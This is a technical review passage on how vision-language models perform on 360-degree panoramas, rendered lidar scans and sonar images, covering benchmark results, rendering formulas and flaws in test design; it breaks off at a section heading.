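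On the real images in ODI-Bench, scores fell when questions required reasoning from a position other than the viewer's own. o3 scored 56.2% from the viewer's position, 46.6% from an imagined position, and 39.6% from the position of another person in the picture. The labeled captions added 25 points to its score from the viewer's position but only 2 from the other person's. GPT-4o scored 32.5% from the other person's position with the image and 29.1% without it, so the image barely helped.

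*PanoWorld*'s fine-tuned model is very good at the first step, giving the correct viewer-relative direction 93.7% of the time. Its accuracy falls to 52.4% after the viewer turns and 47.2% after the viewer faces a named object, even though the second step is just a subtraction for a simple turn. Better localization alone would therefore not solve the problem, at least for this model.

### The same model on different tests

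Current scores leave much room for improvement on all the benchmarks, but the types of question that are hard differ from one benchmark to another. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was tested on three of them, scored 3.8% on PCSR-Bench's turning questions, 23.6% on PanoSpace-Bench's, and 33.8% on the OmniCoT group that covers turns and angles. PanoSpace-Bench's questions are multiple choice, while the OmniCoT group includes questions whose answer is an angle, for which 90 or 180 degrees may be a good guess. Accuracy after a turn is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the question and answer format.

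The order of difficulty changes too. GPT-5 did best on OmniCoT's turning and angle questions, at 57.3%, and worst on chains of relations between objects, at 24.4%. On PanoSpace-Bench, MiMo-V2.5 scored 42.8% on where objects are after a turn but only 26.8% on where they are before it. A model normally has to locate an object before it can work out the effect of a turn, so differences in the answer options probably explain part of the gap. *PanoWorld* doesn't report chance levels, which would settle this. Each category has 250 questions, so the margin of error is about 6 points.

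Models usually score lower when they answer in their own words than when they choose from options. On ODI-Bench, o3 fell from 62.6% with options to 49.5 out of 100 without them. GPT-4o graded the free answers and could award partial credit, so the two numbers are not quite on the same scale. Options can also mislead a model. Intern-S1, an open model, answered 40.9% of counting questions correctly when choosing from a list, but scored 64.0 out of 100 when it wrote the number itself.

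On ODI-Bench, GPT-4o scored 74.4% on questions about object attributes, such as color and material, and 43.2% on viewer-relative direction, in good part because common sense can answer many of the attribute questions. Without seeing the images, it still answered 58.9% of the attribute questions correctly. Seeing them added 15.5 points on attributes and 21.3 points on direction.

Prompting also affects scores. When He and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step before answering, Qwen2.5-VL-72B rose from 26.5% to 35.3%, but GPT-5 fell from 42.7% to 39.7% and Gemini 3 Flash from 40.0% to 28.4%. GPT-5 therefore leads Gemini 3 Flash by 11 points in the main OmniCoT results, which use step-by-step prompting, but by less than 3 when both answer directly. Scoring rules can also change the gaps between models. When Chen and colleagues accepted synonyms and small differences in wording,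 LLaVA-OneVision-7B gained 20.6 points, while the average model gained 4.8.

### Template questions and familiar rooms

Software generated most of the questions in OSR-Bench and PCSR-Bench from templates, which makes very large tests easy to produce, but models may respond to the fixed wording. To check this on OmniCoT, He and colleagues wrote two paraphrases of each of 6,175 questions. The scores of the six models they report changed by at most 1.5 points, so wording had little effect. However, the paraphrases kept the same reasoning steps, so the results don't show how a model would handle the less orderly questions that people ask.

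Template questions can also be faulty. People reviewed 850 PCSR-Bench questions and found 5.65% ambiguous and 5.41% bad enough to remove. A few percent of faulty questions can't explain a score near chance, but they matter when two good models differ by 3 points.

The choice of rooms is a larger limit. OSR-Bench, PCSR-Bench and the rendered part of OmniCoT draw on the same panorama collection, ReplicaPano, and OSR-Bench and OmniCoT share a second one, so their results are not independent. PCSR-Bench has an average of 100 images per environment, but its published margins of error treat the questions as independent, so the margins are probably too narrow. Its images are only 1,024 pixels wide, or less than 3 pixels per degree, which is enough to show a sofa but not small objects across a room.

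On 200 panoramas that He and colleagues took with a consumer 360-degree camera, GPT-5 scored 29.5% and Gemini 3 Flash scored 30.1%. GPT-5's score was 10 points lower than on rendered rooms, and Gemini's was slightly higher. Experts wrote new questions for the real images by hand, so the changes in score combine the effect of the questions with that of real cameras and rooms. ODI-Bench is the best of the five for outdoor use because its images include streets and landscapes, but it doesn't test the decisions a driver or a vehicle has to make.

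### Drawing a map before answering

Dongfang and colleagues tried to find out how the models represented the layout of a room. Before answering, a model had to place the objects on a top-down map of the room, divided into 10 by 10 squares. An object counted as correct if it was within two squares of its true position. Because a panorama has no fixed front, the scoring software also rotated each map and kept the rotation that matched best.

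Even with this allowance, the maps were poor. GPT-4o placed a third of its objects correctly and found about a fifth of the real ones. Some low scores reflect formatting errors instead of poor vision. Janus-Pro-7B, for example, produced a readable map only 4.3% of the time, compared with 97.5% for GPT-4o.

Drawing a map raised all eight models' counting scores by 2 to 16 points, on a scale that gives partial credit for near misses. But seven of the eight did worse on direction questions when they drew one, with GPT-4o falling from 28.5% to 21.6%. A map that puts a chair on the wrong side of the room can still show the right number of chairs, but it gives the wrong direction.

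OSR-Bench also uses negative sampling, which adds the names of objects that are not in the room to the prompts and questions. In 77% to 88% of the scenes, depending on the model, the resulting map included at least one object that wasn't there. About 20% of the object types on GPT-4o's maps were absent from the room. A tester who lists possible objects in a prompt should therefore expect some of them to appear in the answers even when they are not in the room.

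With these extra names, GPT-4o's score rose from 34.2% to 43.5% on distance, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rose from 7.4% to 23.0% on direction. These results don't support Dongfang and colleagues' claim that the names lowered every model's spatial reasoning. However, a judge model scored these answers, while simple text matching scored the earlier ones, so neither the rises nor the falls reliably measure the names' effect.

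### How much of the failure comes from the panorama

Yang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both cite earlier research showing that models also struggle to imagine a scene from another viewpoint in ordinary photographs. A low score on changed-viewpoint questions about panoramas may therefore have little to do with the panoramic format. None of the five main experiments uses the same questions with matching ordinary photographs, so they cannot separate the effect of the format from a general difficulty with changing viewpoint.

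The nearest comparison is a search task in *PanoWorld*, in which a model has to find an object or a path and give its direction. The model either receives an ordinary view and turns step by step before answering, or receives the whole panorama and answers at once. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 32.3% of the time with ordinary views and 46.9% with panoramas. Qwen3.5-9B scored 18.9% and 19.4%, and Qwen3-VL-8B dropped from 19.1% to 13.1%. The two procedures differ too much to isolate the effect of the image format, but the poor results with ordinary views show that the task is hard even without the distortion.

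A paired test can measure the two causes separately. From each panorama, the tester renders an ordinary photograph 90 degrees wide, aimed at the stated front, and chooses an object that appears in it. Both images need the same number of pixels per degree. The tester then asks where the object is now and where it would be after a 90-degree turn. The right answers are the same for both images. With invented scores, the result might be:

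| | Where is it now? | Where is it after the turn? |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 90% | 55% |
| Panorama | 78% | 45% |

Here, adding a turn to the question lowers the score by 35 points with a photograph and 33 with a panorama. Replacing the photograph with a panorama lowers it by only 12 points without a turn and 10 with one, so converting the image to another format could recover at most about 10 points on the turning questions. Objects behind the viewer need a separate set of questions, because they don't appear in the photograph and are the ones most likely to cross the panorama's seam.

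The last part of the test uses no image. The tester writes, "The lamp is 30 degrees to your right. You turn 90 degrees to the right. Where is the lamp now?" The correct answer is 60 degrees to the left. If the model answers nearly all of these questions correctly, its errors on the images come from misreading the bearing or from failing to apply the rule to a picture. Asking the model for the bearing in degrees before the turn shows which of the two caused an error.

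## Rendering lidar scans as pictures and testing on them

A spinning lidar scanner covers the full circle around it, like a 360-degree camera, but it measures distances, by timing the echoes of its laser pulses. The light travels out and back, so the distance to the surface is

r = ct/2

where c is the speed of light and t is the time until the echo arrives. An echo after 200 nanoseconds comes from 30 meters away. The distance and the direction of the laser together give one point in 3D space.

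A spinning lidar scanner measures a vertical line of points at once and turns to sweep that line around the full circle (*Revisiting LiDAR Registration and Reconstruction*, 2021). The VLP-16, a small scanner described in *Drift Reduced Navigation with Deep Explainable Features* (2022), has 16 lasers that cover 15 degrees above and below the horizontal, and it takes a reading every 0.2 degrees as it turns. One turn yields at most 16 × 1,800 = 28,800 points, about 1.4% of the number of pixels in a 1,920 × 1,080 photograph.

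The points spread out with distance. At 20 meters, neighboring points from this scanner are 7 centimeters apart horizontally but 70 centimeters apart vertically, so a pedestrian half a meter wide and 1.7 meters tall returns about 17 points. At 40 meters, the same pedestrian returns about four.

General vision-language models accept pictures, not lists of 3D points, so a lidar scan has to be drawn as a picture first. Some systems, such as *DepthVision* (2025), use an image generator to turn the scan into something like a photograph. It is simpler to draw the measured points directly, in one of three common views.

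### Range images

A range image keeps the scanner's own layout, with one row per laser and one column per horizontal direction. Each pixel stores a distance. Che, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Into the LidarVerse*, give the conversion for a point x meters ahead of the scanner, y meters to its left and z meters above it:

r = √(x² + y² + z²), θ = atan2(y, x), φ = arcsin(z/r)

Here θ is the horizontal angle, positive to the left, and φ is the angle above the horizontal. In an image W pixels wide and H pixels high, with both angles in degrees, the point lands at

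column = W(1/2 − θ/360)

row = H(φ_top − φ)/(φ_top − φ_bottom)

A point 10 meters ahead, 10 meters to the left and 1 meter below a VLP-16 is 14.2 meters away, at θ = 45 degrees and φ = −4 degrees, so 14.2 goes into column 675, row 10.

When several points fall on one pixel, Che and colleagues keep the nearest. They also store a mask that marks the pixels without an echo. Open sky returns no echo, and recording it as zero would make it look like a surface touching the scanner.

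A range image preserves nearly all of the scan, but its shape is poorly suited to a vision-language model. The VLP-16's image is 1,800 by 16 pixels, which makes it shorter than one of Claude's 28-pixel patches. Stretching the image vertically about ninefold restores natural proportions. The software should repeat rows instead of blending them, because neighboring pixels can show surfaces meters apart. Blending a car at 10 meters with a wall at 30 would create a false surface at 20.

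A full-circle range image is also a panorama, so it has a seam behind the scanner, and the seam checks for 360-degree photographs apply to it. Distortion near the poles hardly matters, since an equirectangular image is stretched horizontally by only 3.5% at 15 degrees from the horizon. *Geometry-to-Image Synthesis-Driven Generative Point Cloud Registration* (2025) projects lidar scans onto an equirectangular grid that lines up with a panoramic photograph. Such an aligned pair makes a good paired test. Objects have nearly the same position and shape in both images, so any drop in accuracy comes from the measurement shift and the missing detail.

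### Bird's-eye and front views

Gong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TRIP-Evaluate*, a benchmark of transportation questions, publish a recipe for the other two views. For the bird's-eye view, they keep the points up to 40 meters to either side and 80 meters ahead, with heights between −2 and 4 meters, and draw them at 0.1 meter per pixel. If x now means meters to the right and y meters ahead, a point lands at

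column = (x + 40)/0.1

row = (80 − y)/0.1

The 80-meter square becomes an image of 800 by 800 pixels, in which a 4.5-meter car is 45 pixels long and a pedestrian half a meter wide is five pixels wide. Each of Claude's patches covers 2.8 by 2.8 meters of ground, so the car has about the area of one patch and the pedestrian fills about 3% of one. Drawing a 20-meter square at the same image size would make the pedestrian 20 pixels wide, but it would space the same few lidar points further apart without adding any.

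A top-down view keeps distances along the ground true to scale, which helps with questions about which object is nearer. It loses height, because everything above one spot on the ground falls on the same pixel. A tree crown can hide a parked car, and a pedestrian is a small blob that could equally be a post. Coloring the points by height restores some of the lost information.

The front view uses a virtual pinhole camera:

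u = f_x · x/y + c_x

v = f_y · (h − z)/y + c_y

Here u and v are the column and row, c_x and c_y mark the image center, f_x and f_y are the horizontal and vertical focal lengths in pixels, and h is the camera height, which Gong and colleagues set to 1.5 meters. Their image is 800 by 600 pixels and covers 90 degrees horizontally and 60 degrees vertically. This gives focal lengths of 400 and 520 pixels, so objects appear 30% taller relative to their width than in a photograph. A vertical view of about 74 degrees would avoid this stretching.

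In this view, a pedestrian 20 meters away is 10 pixels wide and 44 tall, an outline closer to those in the photographs a model was trained on. But with a 16-laser scanner, the scan lines would be about 18 pixels apart, so the pedestrian would be two or three short rows of dots. Distant points also show through the gaps between near ones. Gong and colleagues draw points from near to far so that close objects hide distant ones. This works only if the software doesn't overwrite filled pixels; otherwise, it would draw a wall over the pedestrian in front of it.

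### What TRIP-Evaluate found

TRIP-Evaluate, published in May 2026, has 837 four-option questions. Of these, 596 are text only, 198 come with an image such as a road sign or an intersection layout, and 43 come with a bird's-eye view and a front view of a lidar scan. The models tested include Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, Qwen2-VL-72B, Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama 3.2 Vision and several models that accept only text.

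Gemini 3 Flash had the best overall score, 88.8%. Qwen2-VL-72B scored 2.9 percentage points higher on the image questions than on text, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 2.4 points higher, but most other models scored lower. On the lidar questions, every model in the comparison scored 29.7 to 57.5 points lower than on text. A drop in that range would take a model from 85% on text to between 28% and 55% on lidar, where guessing gives 25%.

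With 43 questions, the margin of error on a lidar score is up to 15 points. Even the smallest drop in score is too large to be due to chance, but a 10-point difference between two models on these questions is weak evidence that one is better.

The cause of the decline is less certain. Gong and colleagues write that it is "not simply a matter of harder questions", but their design can't establish this because the three groups contain different questions. Many of the text questions are about regulations or formulas, while the lidar questions are about objects and their positions. Comparing only questions labeled as scene understanding is fairer, and the lidar score was still 57.1 points lower on those, though each lidar group in this breakdown has 6 to 24 questions. Asking the lidar questions about camera images of the same scenes would show how much of the decline comes from the sensor.

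OpenAI's gpt-oss models accept only text, yet they scored just 7.7 points lower on the full benchmark than on its text questions, where they exceeded 85%. This implies they scored about 60% on the questions with pictures, which they could not see. Unless the team supplied the pictures in some other form, many of those questions can be answered from their wording alone. Most of them use ordinary images, so the lidar questions may be less affected, but checking this requires testing models on them without the pictures.

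Adding a lidar picture to a photograph can still help. In *ObsDriveBench*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B driving questions with camera images alone and then with a bird's-eye lidar view added. Its accuracy rose from 64.2% to 73.0% on night scenes and from 55.9% to 62.9% in rain. DriveLMM-o1, a driving model fine-tuned on photographs from the same dataset, did not improve. A control with the lidar view of a different scene would show whether Qwen2.5-VL used the lidar points.

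Models seem to be worse at judging how observable an object is in a lidar picture than in a camera picture. Yan and colleagues asked models whether an object was fully, partly or not at all observable in each sensor's picture. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 63.8% of the time for the camera and 42.9% for lidar, while GPT-5 was right 48.8% and 46.6% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro also helped write the reference labels, which people then checked, so its scores may be slightly inflated.

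### Recognizing trucks from the roadside

A scanner beside a road records each passing vehicle many times, and software can combine those scans into a denser picture. Two studies used this approach on recordings from 2019 at a truck scale in Southern California, made with a 32-laser scanner on a two-meter platform. Li, Wei and Kamga (2025), in *Investigating Vision-Language Model for Point Cloud-based Vehicle Classification*, tested Gemini 1.5. Li, Shang and Wei (2026), in *Bridging the Modality Gap in Roadside LiDAR*, tested models that match images to labels or examples, and they describe the preparation in most detail:

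1. Separate each vehicle from the background and follow it from scan to scan.
2. Remove stray points. The software averages each point's distance to its 20 nearest neighbors and deletes the point if that average is more than one standard deviation above the mean for the vehicle.
3. Line up the successive scans and merge them.
4. Turn the vehicle to a standard direction and draw it from the side, storing in each pixel the depth of the nearest point.
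5. Smooth the picture to remove specks while keeping the edges sharp.

Li, Wei and Kamga had Gemini 1.5 classify vehicles into 12 classes using few-shot prompting, which puts labeled example pictures into the prompt before the picture to classify. The scores below are F1, averaged over the classes. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of a model's detections that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it finds).

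| Number of examples | Original pictures | Processed pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 9 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

Processing the pictures helped overall at every setting, but using more than three examples did not help further. Scores for individual classes were unstable. The score for a bobtail, a truck tractor without a trailer, fell from 0.88 with seven examples to 0.47 with nine. Passenger cars scored higher in the original pictures at four of the five settings, so a test on cars alone would have suggested that processing usually hurts.

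The 2026 study has 20 classes and a steadier method. CLIP, an OpenAI model from 2021, turns every picture into a vector. The software averages the vectors of the examples in each class and assigns a new picture to the class with the closest average. Each result is the mean of ten runs with different random examples:

| Examples per class | CLIP-B/32, unsmoothed | CLIP-B/32, smoothed | CLIP-L/14, unsmoothed | CLIP-L/14, smoothed |
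|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 30 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

Examples clearly help here, and most of the gain comes from the first 16. Smoothing raised the larger model's score but lowered the smaller one's. Li, Shang and Wei suggest that small models rely more on fine point texture, but the two models also differ in patch size (32 and 14 pixels). A rendering tuned on one model may therefore lower another's score. All four columns use merged scans, so the study doesn't measure how much merging contributed.

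With no examples, CLIP relied on written class descriptions and did no better than guessing. The descriptions may have caused this rather than the lidar images, because those for different truck types produced nearly identical vectors. A model that can't distinguish the phrases "53 ft container" and "40 ft container" would fail on photographs too. Running CLIP on frames from the site's synchronized video camera, which the researchers used to label the vehicles, would have shown whether the problem was the descriptions or the lidar images.

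### Encoders built for lidar

PointNet, a small network that reads 3D points directly, scored 0.705 on the trucks after training on the same 30 examples per class. CLIP scored 0.62, but its results varied far less between runs. Before general models became good enough to try on renderings, several teams hoped to combine the strengths of both kinds of model by connecting a lidar encoder to language.

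The best-known early attempt is *LidarCLIP*, which Hess, Tonderski and colleagues first released in 2022. Few lidar scans come with captions, but vehicles record millions of scans together with photographs, so the team trained a lidar encoder to produce the same vector for a scan as CLIP produces for the matching photograph. LidarCLIP's accuracy, averaged over five classes of road users, was 43.6%. Two methods that gave CLIP renderings from several viewpoints scored 29.1% and 31.1%, even though they received each object already cut out. Accuracy with camera images was 58.6%. Hess and colleagues conclude that rendering works for dense scans of single objects but not for sparse driving scenes. Because their evidence concerns CLIP, we can infer little from it about current models.

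In *LiDAR-LLM*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) connected a lidar encoder to the language model LLaMA. To make 420,000 pairs of scans and captions, they had other models caption the camera images, then had GPT-4 remove words about color and weather, which a scan doesn't record. LiDAR-LLM's output shared more words with captions made this way than did the output of image models given the lidar depth as a picture. Stock phrases about parked cars and pedestrians also raise a word-matching score, whether or not the scan shows them.

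*Do LiDAR Language Models Really Understand Spatio-temporal Relationships?* (Yang, Akkoyun and colleagues, September 2026) found that two later models of this type barely used the scan on many questions. Both models feed LidarCLIP features to Vicuna, a language model from 2023. On 10,000 questions about 150 driving scenes, they scored 36.7% and 36.2%, while always answering "A" or "no" scores 34.7%. On 348 pairs of scenes where the same question has opposite answers, one model got both right only 43 times. It also missed all 302 cases of an object moving left or right. Using an encoder made for lidar therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's answers depend on the scan. The same paired questions would work just as well for testing models on renderings.

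### Varying one setting at a time

A model may score low on a rendered scan because of how the scan was drawn. To check this, the tester starts with a standard rendering and changes one setting, keeping the scenes, questions and everything else the same.

Ameen, Soilán and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models to road inventory with non-photorealistic Point Cloud visualization*, tested the effect of color. They rendered 12 stretches of Portuguese road in four colorings: true color from a camera, two kinds of artificial shading, and false color computed from properties such as height and echo strength. They kept the viewpoint fixed and the point size at 4. Models had to report which of ten things, such as trees, poles and guardrails, were present. True color usually scored highest, but the differences were small. Averaged over the four colorings, the F1 scores were 0.97 for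 GPT-5, 0.86 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.78 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.69 for Qwen2.5-VL.

GPT-5's result shows that a general model can read a lidar rendering very well when the scan is dense. These scans, from a mapping vehicle, had 100 points per square meter of road, whereas a VLP-16 lidar puts about 20 points on each square meter of a surface facing it at 20 meters. The task was also easier than TRIP-Evaluate's, since a road or a building fills much of the picture. Most of the missed objects were thin or small, such as guardrails and traffic signs.

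The finding that color hardly matters is weaker than it looks. The published precision, recall and accuracy figures imply that "present" was the right answer about 53% of the time, so a model that always gave that answer would have an F1 score of 0.69. Qwen2.5-VL did no better than that, and GPT-5 was close to perfect. Neither leaves much room for color to change the score. On a harder task it could matter, because the color scale decides how clearly an object stands out. With 256 gray levels spread evenly over 63 meters, a pedestrian half a meter in front of a wall differs from it by two levels. *Simultaneous Diffusion Sampling for Conditional LiDAR Generation* (2024) uses a logarithmic scale instead,

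brightness = log₂(d + 1)/6

where d is the distance in meters. The same gap is then about five levels at 5 meters from the scanner but less than one at 40.

Ameen and colleagues left the viewpoint for future work. A full test would cover four settings:

| Setting | Versions to compare | How it can change the score |
|---|---|---|
| Coloring | By distance, by height, all white | An object blends into its background or stands out from it |
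| Point size | 1, 4 and 8 pixels | Small dots leave gaps, and large ones swallow thin objects |
| Viewpoint | Front, from above, at an angle | Height disappears, or the empty "shadow" behind each object comes into view |
| Density | All laser rows, every second row, every fourth row | Small and distant objects lose their last few points |

Deleting laser rows from a 64-laser scan imitates a 32- or 16-laser scanner while keeping the scene identical, which would not be possible with two real scanners.

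With one standard rendering and two alternatives for each setting, the tester shows the model nine pictures of every scene. Comparing the eight alternatives with the standard requires Holm's correction, which raises the number of scenes needed to detect a 10-point loss from about 180 to about 290. Point size and density also need to be tested together, because large dots that help with a sparse scan may clutter a dense one. If the tester then adopts the best of the nine renderings, that rendering should be scored again on new scenes, because part of its lead is probably due to luck.

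## Testing on sonar images

Water absorbs and scatters light, so vessels and underwater robots often rely on sound instead of lidar. Like lidar, sonar measures distance from the delay of an echo, with r = ct/2. Sound travels at about 1,500 meters per second in seawater, so an echo from 30 meters away arrives after 40 milliseconds.

An imaging sonar sends each pulse into a wide fan of water in front of it. The echo reaches each receiver in a row at a slightly different moment, and software converts these differences into an azimuth, or left-right direction. *Feature Geometry for Stereo Sidescan and Forward-looking Sonar* (2025) calls this step beamforming. The resulting image is a grid of echo strengths, with one axis for azimuth and one for distance.

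### Why up in the picture is not up in the world

Each pixel of a photograph gives the direction of a point but not its distance. *SONIC* (2023) points out that a sonar pixel has the opposite gap, because it gives distance and azimuth but not height. A point at distance r, azimuth θ and elevation φ (its angle above or below the sonar's own level) lies at

forward = r cos(φ) cos(θ)

sideways = r cos(φ) sin(θ)

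up = r sin(φ)

The image records range (r) and azimuth (θ) but not elevation (φ). The sonar in *Sonar-MASt3R* (2026), for example, has a beam 20 degrees high. At 10 meters, it covers an arc from 1.7 meters above the sonar's level to 1.7 meters below it, and everything on that arc falls on one pixel. According to *AONeuS* (2024), the pixel's brightness is proportional to the sum of the echoes from the arc, so a buoy near the top and a rock near the bottom can merge into one bright spot.

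Software usually draws the grid with the sonar at the bottom, so "up" in the picture means "farther away". A fish 1.5 meters directly above a rock that is 10 meters ahead is 10.11 meters from the sonar, so it appears 11 centimeters behind the rock in the picture. A question written for a photograph, such as "what is above the rock?", therefore has a different answer or none.

A sonar image can be drawn as a rectangle or a fan. In a rectangle, a flat wall 5 meters ahead looks curved, because the distance to it at an angle θ from straight ahead is 5/cos(θ) meters, or 7.1 meters at 45 degrees. In a fan, the wall looks straight. A test report should state which layout the model received, as it would for a 360-degree image.

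Movement also looks unfamiliar in sonar images. *BRINA* (2026), a navigation method for marine vehicles, notes that the distance a sonar measures is not the distance along the seabed. For a sonar 3 meters above a flat bottom, a stone 4 meters ahead along the ground is 5 meters away. If the vehicle advances 1 meter, the measured distance falls by 0.76 meters for that stone and by 0.99 meters for one 20 meters ahead. Nearby things therefore move through the sonar image slowest, the reverse of video from a moving car.

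Side-scan sonar maps the seabed using an instrument towed by a ship. The instrument sends fan-shaped pulses to both sides, typically out to 100 meters, according to *Surveys & Wrecks*, a page by the US ocean agency NOAA. Each pulse adds one line to the image, so one axis shows distance from the ship's track and the other shows position along it. *Tutorial*, from the underwater sound education site DOSITS, explains that the middle of the image is the instrument's path and the blank strip beside it represents the time the sound spends traveling through water. Someone used to aerial photographs could easily mistake that strip for a road. NOAA adds that most side-scan systems give no depth information.

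Brightness has no fixed meaning in sonar images. In the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *How sidescan sonar works*, soft mud appears dark, and hard crusts and shells appear bright. DOSITS, by contrast, describes images in which darker means a stronger echo, and NOAA lets the operator choose the convention.

### Shadows, grain and fading

An object on the seabed blocks sound from reaching the ground behind it, and the missing echoes leave a shadow in the image. DOSITS's *How is sound used to find objects on the ocean bottom?* shows such shadows as white in one image and black in another with reversed colors. On a flat seabed, the shadow reveals the object's height:

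object height = H × L/R

H is the sonar's height above the seabed, L is the length of the shadow, and R is the distance from the sonar to the shadow's far end. When the sonar is 10 meters above the seabed, a rock 1 meter tall casts a shadow 3 meters long if the shadow ends 30 meters from the sonar, and 6 meters long if it ends 60 meters away.

A model that treats a sonar image as a photograph could mistake an object and its shadow for two objects, such as a small bright stone next to a long dark log. A tester can check for this error by asking the model to count the objects, filling in the shadow with texture from the surrounding seabed, and asking again. The true number stays the same, so a lower second answer suggests that the model had counted the shadow.

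Ignoring shadows would also be a mistake. VideoRay's *simple image narration*, a training manual from a maker of underwater robots, describes a bent pipe that sticks up from the seabed. All parts of the pipe are about equally far from the sonar, so its echo is a straight line and only the shadow shows the bend. Shadows can also hide obstacles. *Conditional GANs for Sonar Image Filtering with Applications to Underwater Occupancy Mapping* (2022) warns that a dark pixel doesn't necessarily mean there is no obstacle, so a robot that steers toward dark areas could hit something.

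The background of a sonar image is grainy. Echoes from many small surfaces within one pixel strengthen or cancel each other, which produces random bright and dark dots called speckle. Reverberation adds unwanted echoes from the seabed, the water's surface and floating particles. Echoes also fade with distance. Su and colleagues use this simplified formula:

signal = S₀ × T/r² × e^(−2αr) + reverberation

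S₀ is the strength of the pulse, T describes how strongly the object reflects sound, and α is the rate at which water absorbs it. The r² term alone makes a barrel's echo 16 times weaker at 20 meters than at 5. A distant barrel looks smaller in a photograph, but in a fan-shaped sonar image it keeps its size and becomes fainter, so a model that judges distance by size will be wrong.

### What SonarBench measured

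SonarBench, which Su and colleagues published in August 2026, is the most detailed test of vision-language models on sonar so far. It uses frames from videos that a sonar and a camera recorded together. The camera frames come in clear, turbid and heavily turbid versions, with the murkiness added by software.

The benchmark has 25 subsets of 150 questions each. Four subsets use sonar alone, twelve use the camera alone, and nine use both. The tasks are recognizing objects, counting them, answering mixed questions about attributes, existence and number, and writing captions, which Su and colleagues score separately. Counting answers must match the exact number. For recognition and the mixed questions, a judge model, Qwen3.8-Max, compares each answer with a reference.

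Qwen3-VL-8B, without any training on the benchmark's data, got these scores:

| Input | Recognition | Counting | Mixed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 25.3% | 40.7% | 30.2% |
| Camera, clear | 41.3% | 71.3% | 40.9% |
| Camera, turbid | 37.3% | 37.3% | 34.7% |
| Camera, heavily turbid | 38.0% | 8.0% | 28.1% |

The model scored lower on sonar images than on clear camera images, by 16.0 percentage points on recognition, 30.6 on counting and 10.7 on the mixed questions. But it also did poorly on the clear camera images, so sonar explains only part of its failure. On recognition, it was wrong 74.7% of the time with sonar and 58.7% with the clear camera, so switching sensors accounts for about a fifth of the sonar errors. The same calculation gives about half for counting and 15% for the mixed questions.

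With 150 questions per subset, each gap has a margin of error of about 11 points, assuming the subsets are unrelated, so the gap on the mixed questions could be due to chance. The pairing is also looser here than elsewhere in the benchmark. Su and colleagues use the same scenes and questions for the camera-only and combined inputs, but for sonar alone they say only that frames may recur.

Heavy turbidity cut counting scores from 71.3% to 8.0%, but recognition scores only from 41.3% to 38.0%. Outlines may stay clear enough to identify an object, or a few kinds of object may be so common in the data that guessing them accounts for much of the recognition score. A run without images would distinguish these explanations, but Su and colleagues don't report one.

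Larger models did no better with sonar. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 29.1% and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B averaged 28.9%, compared with 32.1% for the 8-billion-parameter model. This is limited evidence against size, because the larger models had no clear advantage on ordinary images either. They averaged 49.8% and 52.0% with the clear camera, against 51.2% for the small model. The 35-billion-parameter model also uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time. The benchmark includes no model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so it can't show whether a model that is much better at interpreting photographs would also be better at interpreting sonar.

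The sonar images seem to contain many of the answers. SonarLLM, which Su and colleagues trained on sonar, scored 64.7% on recognition, 84.7% on counting and 66.5% on the mixed questions. It counted more accurately with sonar than with the clear camera (66.0%). SonarBench has no human baseline. Scores from trained sonar operators would give a firmer estimate of what the images show, since a trained model can also learn which answers are common in a dataset.

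### Adding sonar to a camera image

In the combined test, each general model received the sonar image first and the camera image second, with a label for each. The scores below are averages over the three tasks and, where a camera image was present, the three turbidity levels. NAUTILUS and OceanGPT-o were trained on underwater material. The "tuned" Qwen3-VL-8B was further trained on the same instructions as SonarLLM but kept its ordinary image encoder.

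| Model | Sonar | Camera | Both | Change from adding sonar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.1% | 37.4% | 41.2% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, tuned | 37.5% | 36.9% | 32.3% | −4.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 30.0% | 32.8% | 41.6% | +8.8 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 30.8% | 33.8% | 37.8% | +4.0 |
| NAUTILUS-7B | 24.2% | 30.2% | 41.7% | +11.5 |
| OceanGPT-o-7B | 12.3% | 19.0% | 26.9% | +7.9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 28.9% | 36.4% | 28.9% | −7.5 |
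| Qwen3.8-27B | 29.1% | 34.4% | 43.7% | +9.3 |
| SonarLLM | 72.0% | 50.9% | 68.7% | +17.8 |

Six of the eight models other than SonarLLM gained on average when sonar was added, but an average gain could come from a single subset. Adding sonar raised Qwen3-VL-8B's counting score in heavily turbid water from 8.0% to 47.3%, while its scores on the other eight subsets fell by an average of 0.7 points. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's counting score in clear water fell from 73.3% to 23.3% when it also received the sonar image.

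Even the counting gains may not come from using the sonar image. NAUTILUS counted correctly 32.7% of the time with sonar alone and 6.0% with the heavily turbid camera image alone, but 62.0% with both. Its combined score was almost the same at every level of turbidity. With both images, the tuned Qwen3-VL-8B scored 36.0% at all three levels, below its 51.3% with sonar alone. This pattern would appear if a model usually gives the same count when it receives two images, and that count is right for many scenes. As with the lidar views, pairing each camera image with the sonar image of a different scene would test this.

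SonarLLM is the only model with large gains on all three tasks. Adding sonar raised its recognition score by 6.0 points in clear water and 36.0 points in heavily turbid water. But its average with camera and sonar images together was 68.7%, below the 72.0% it got from sonar alone, so adding a poor camera image to a good sonar image can also lower a model's score.

### Artificial murk and a home advantage

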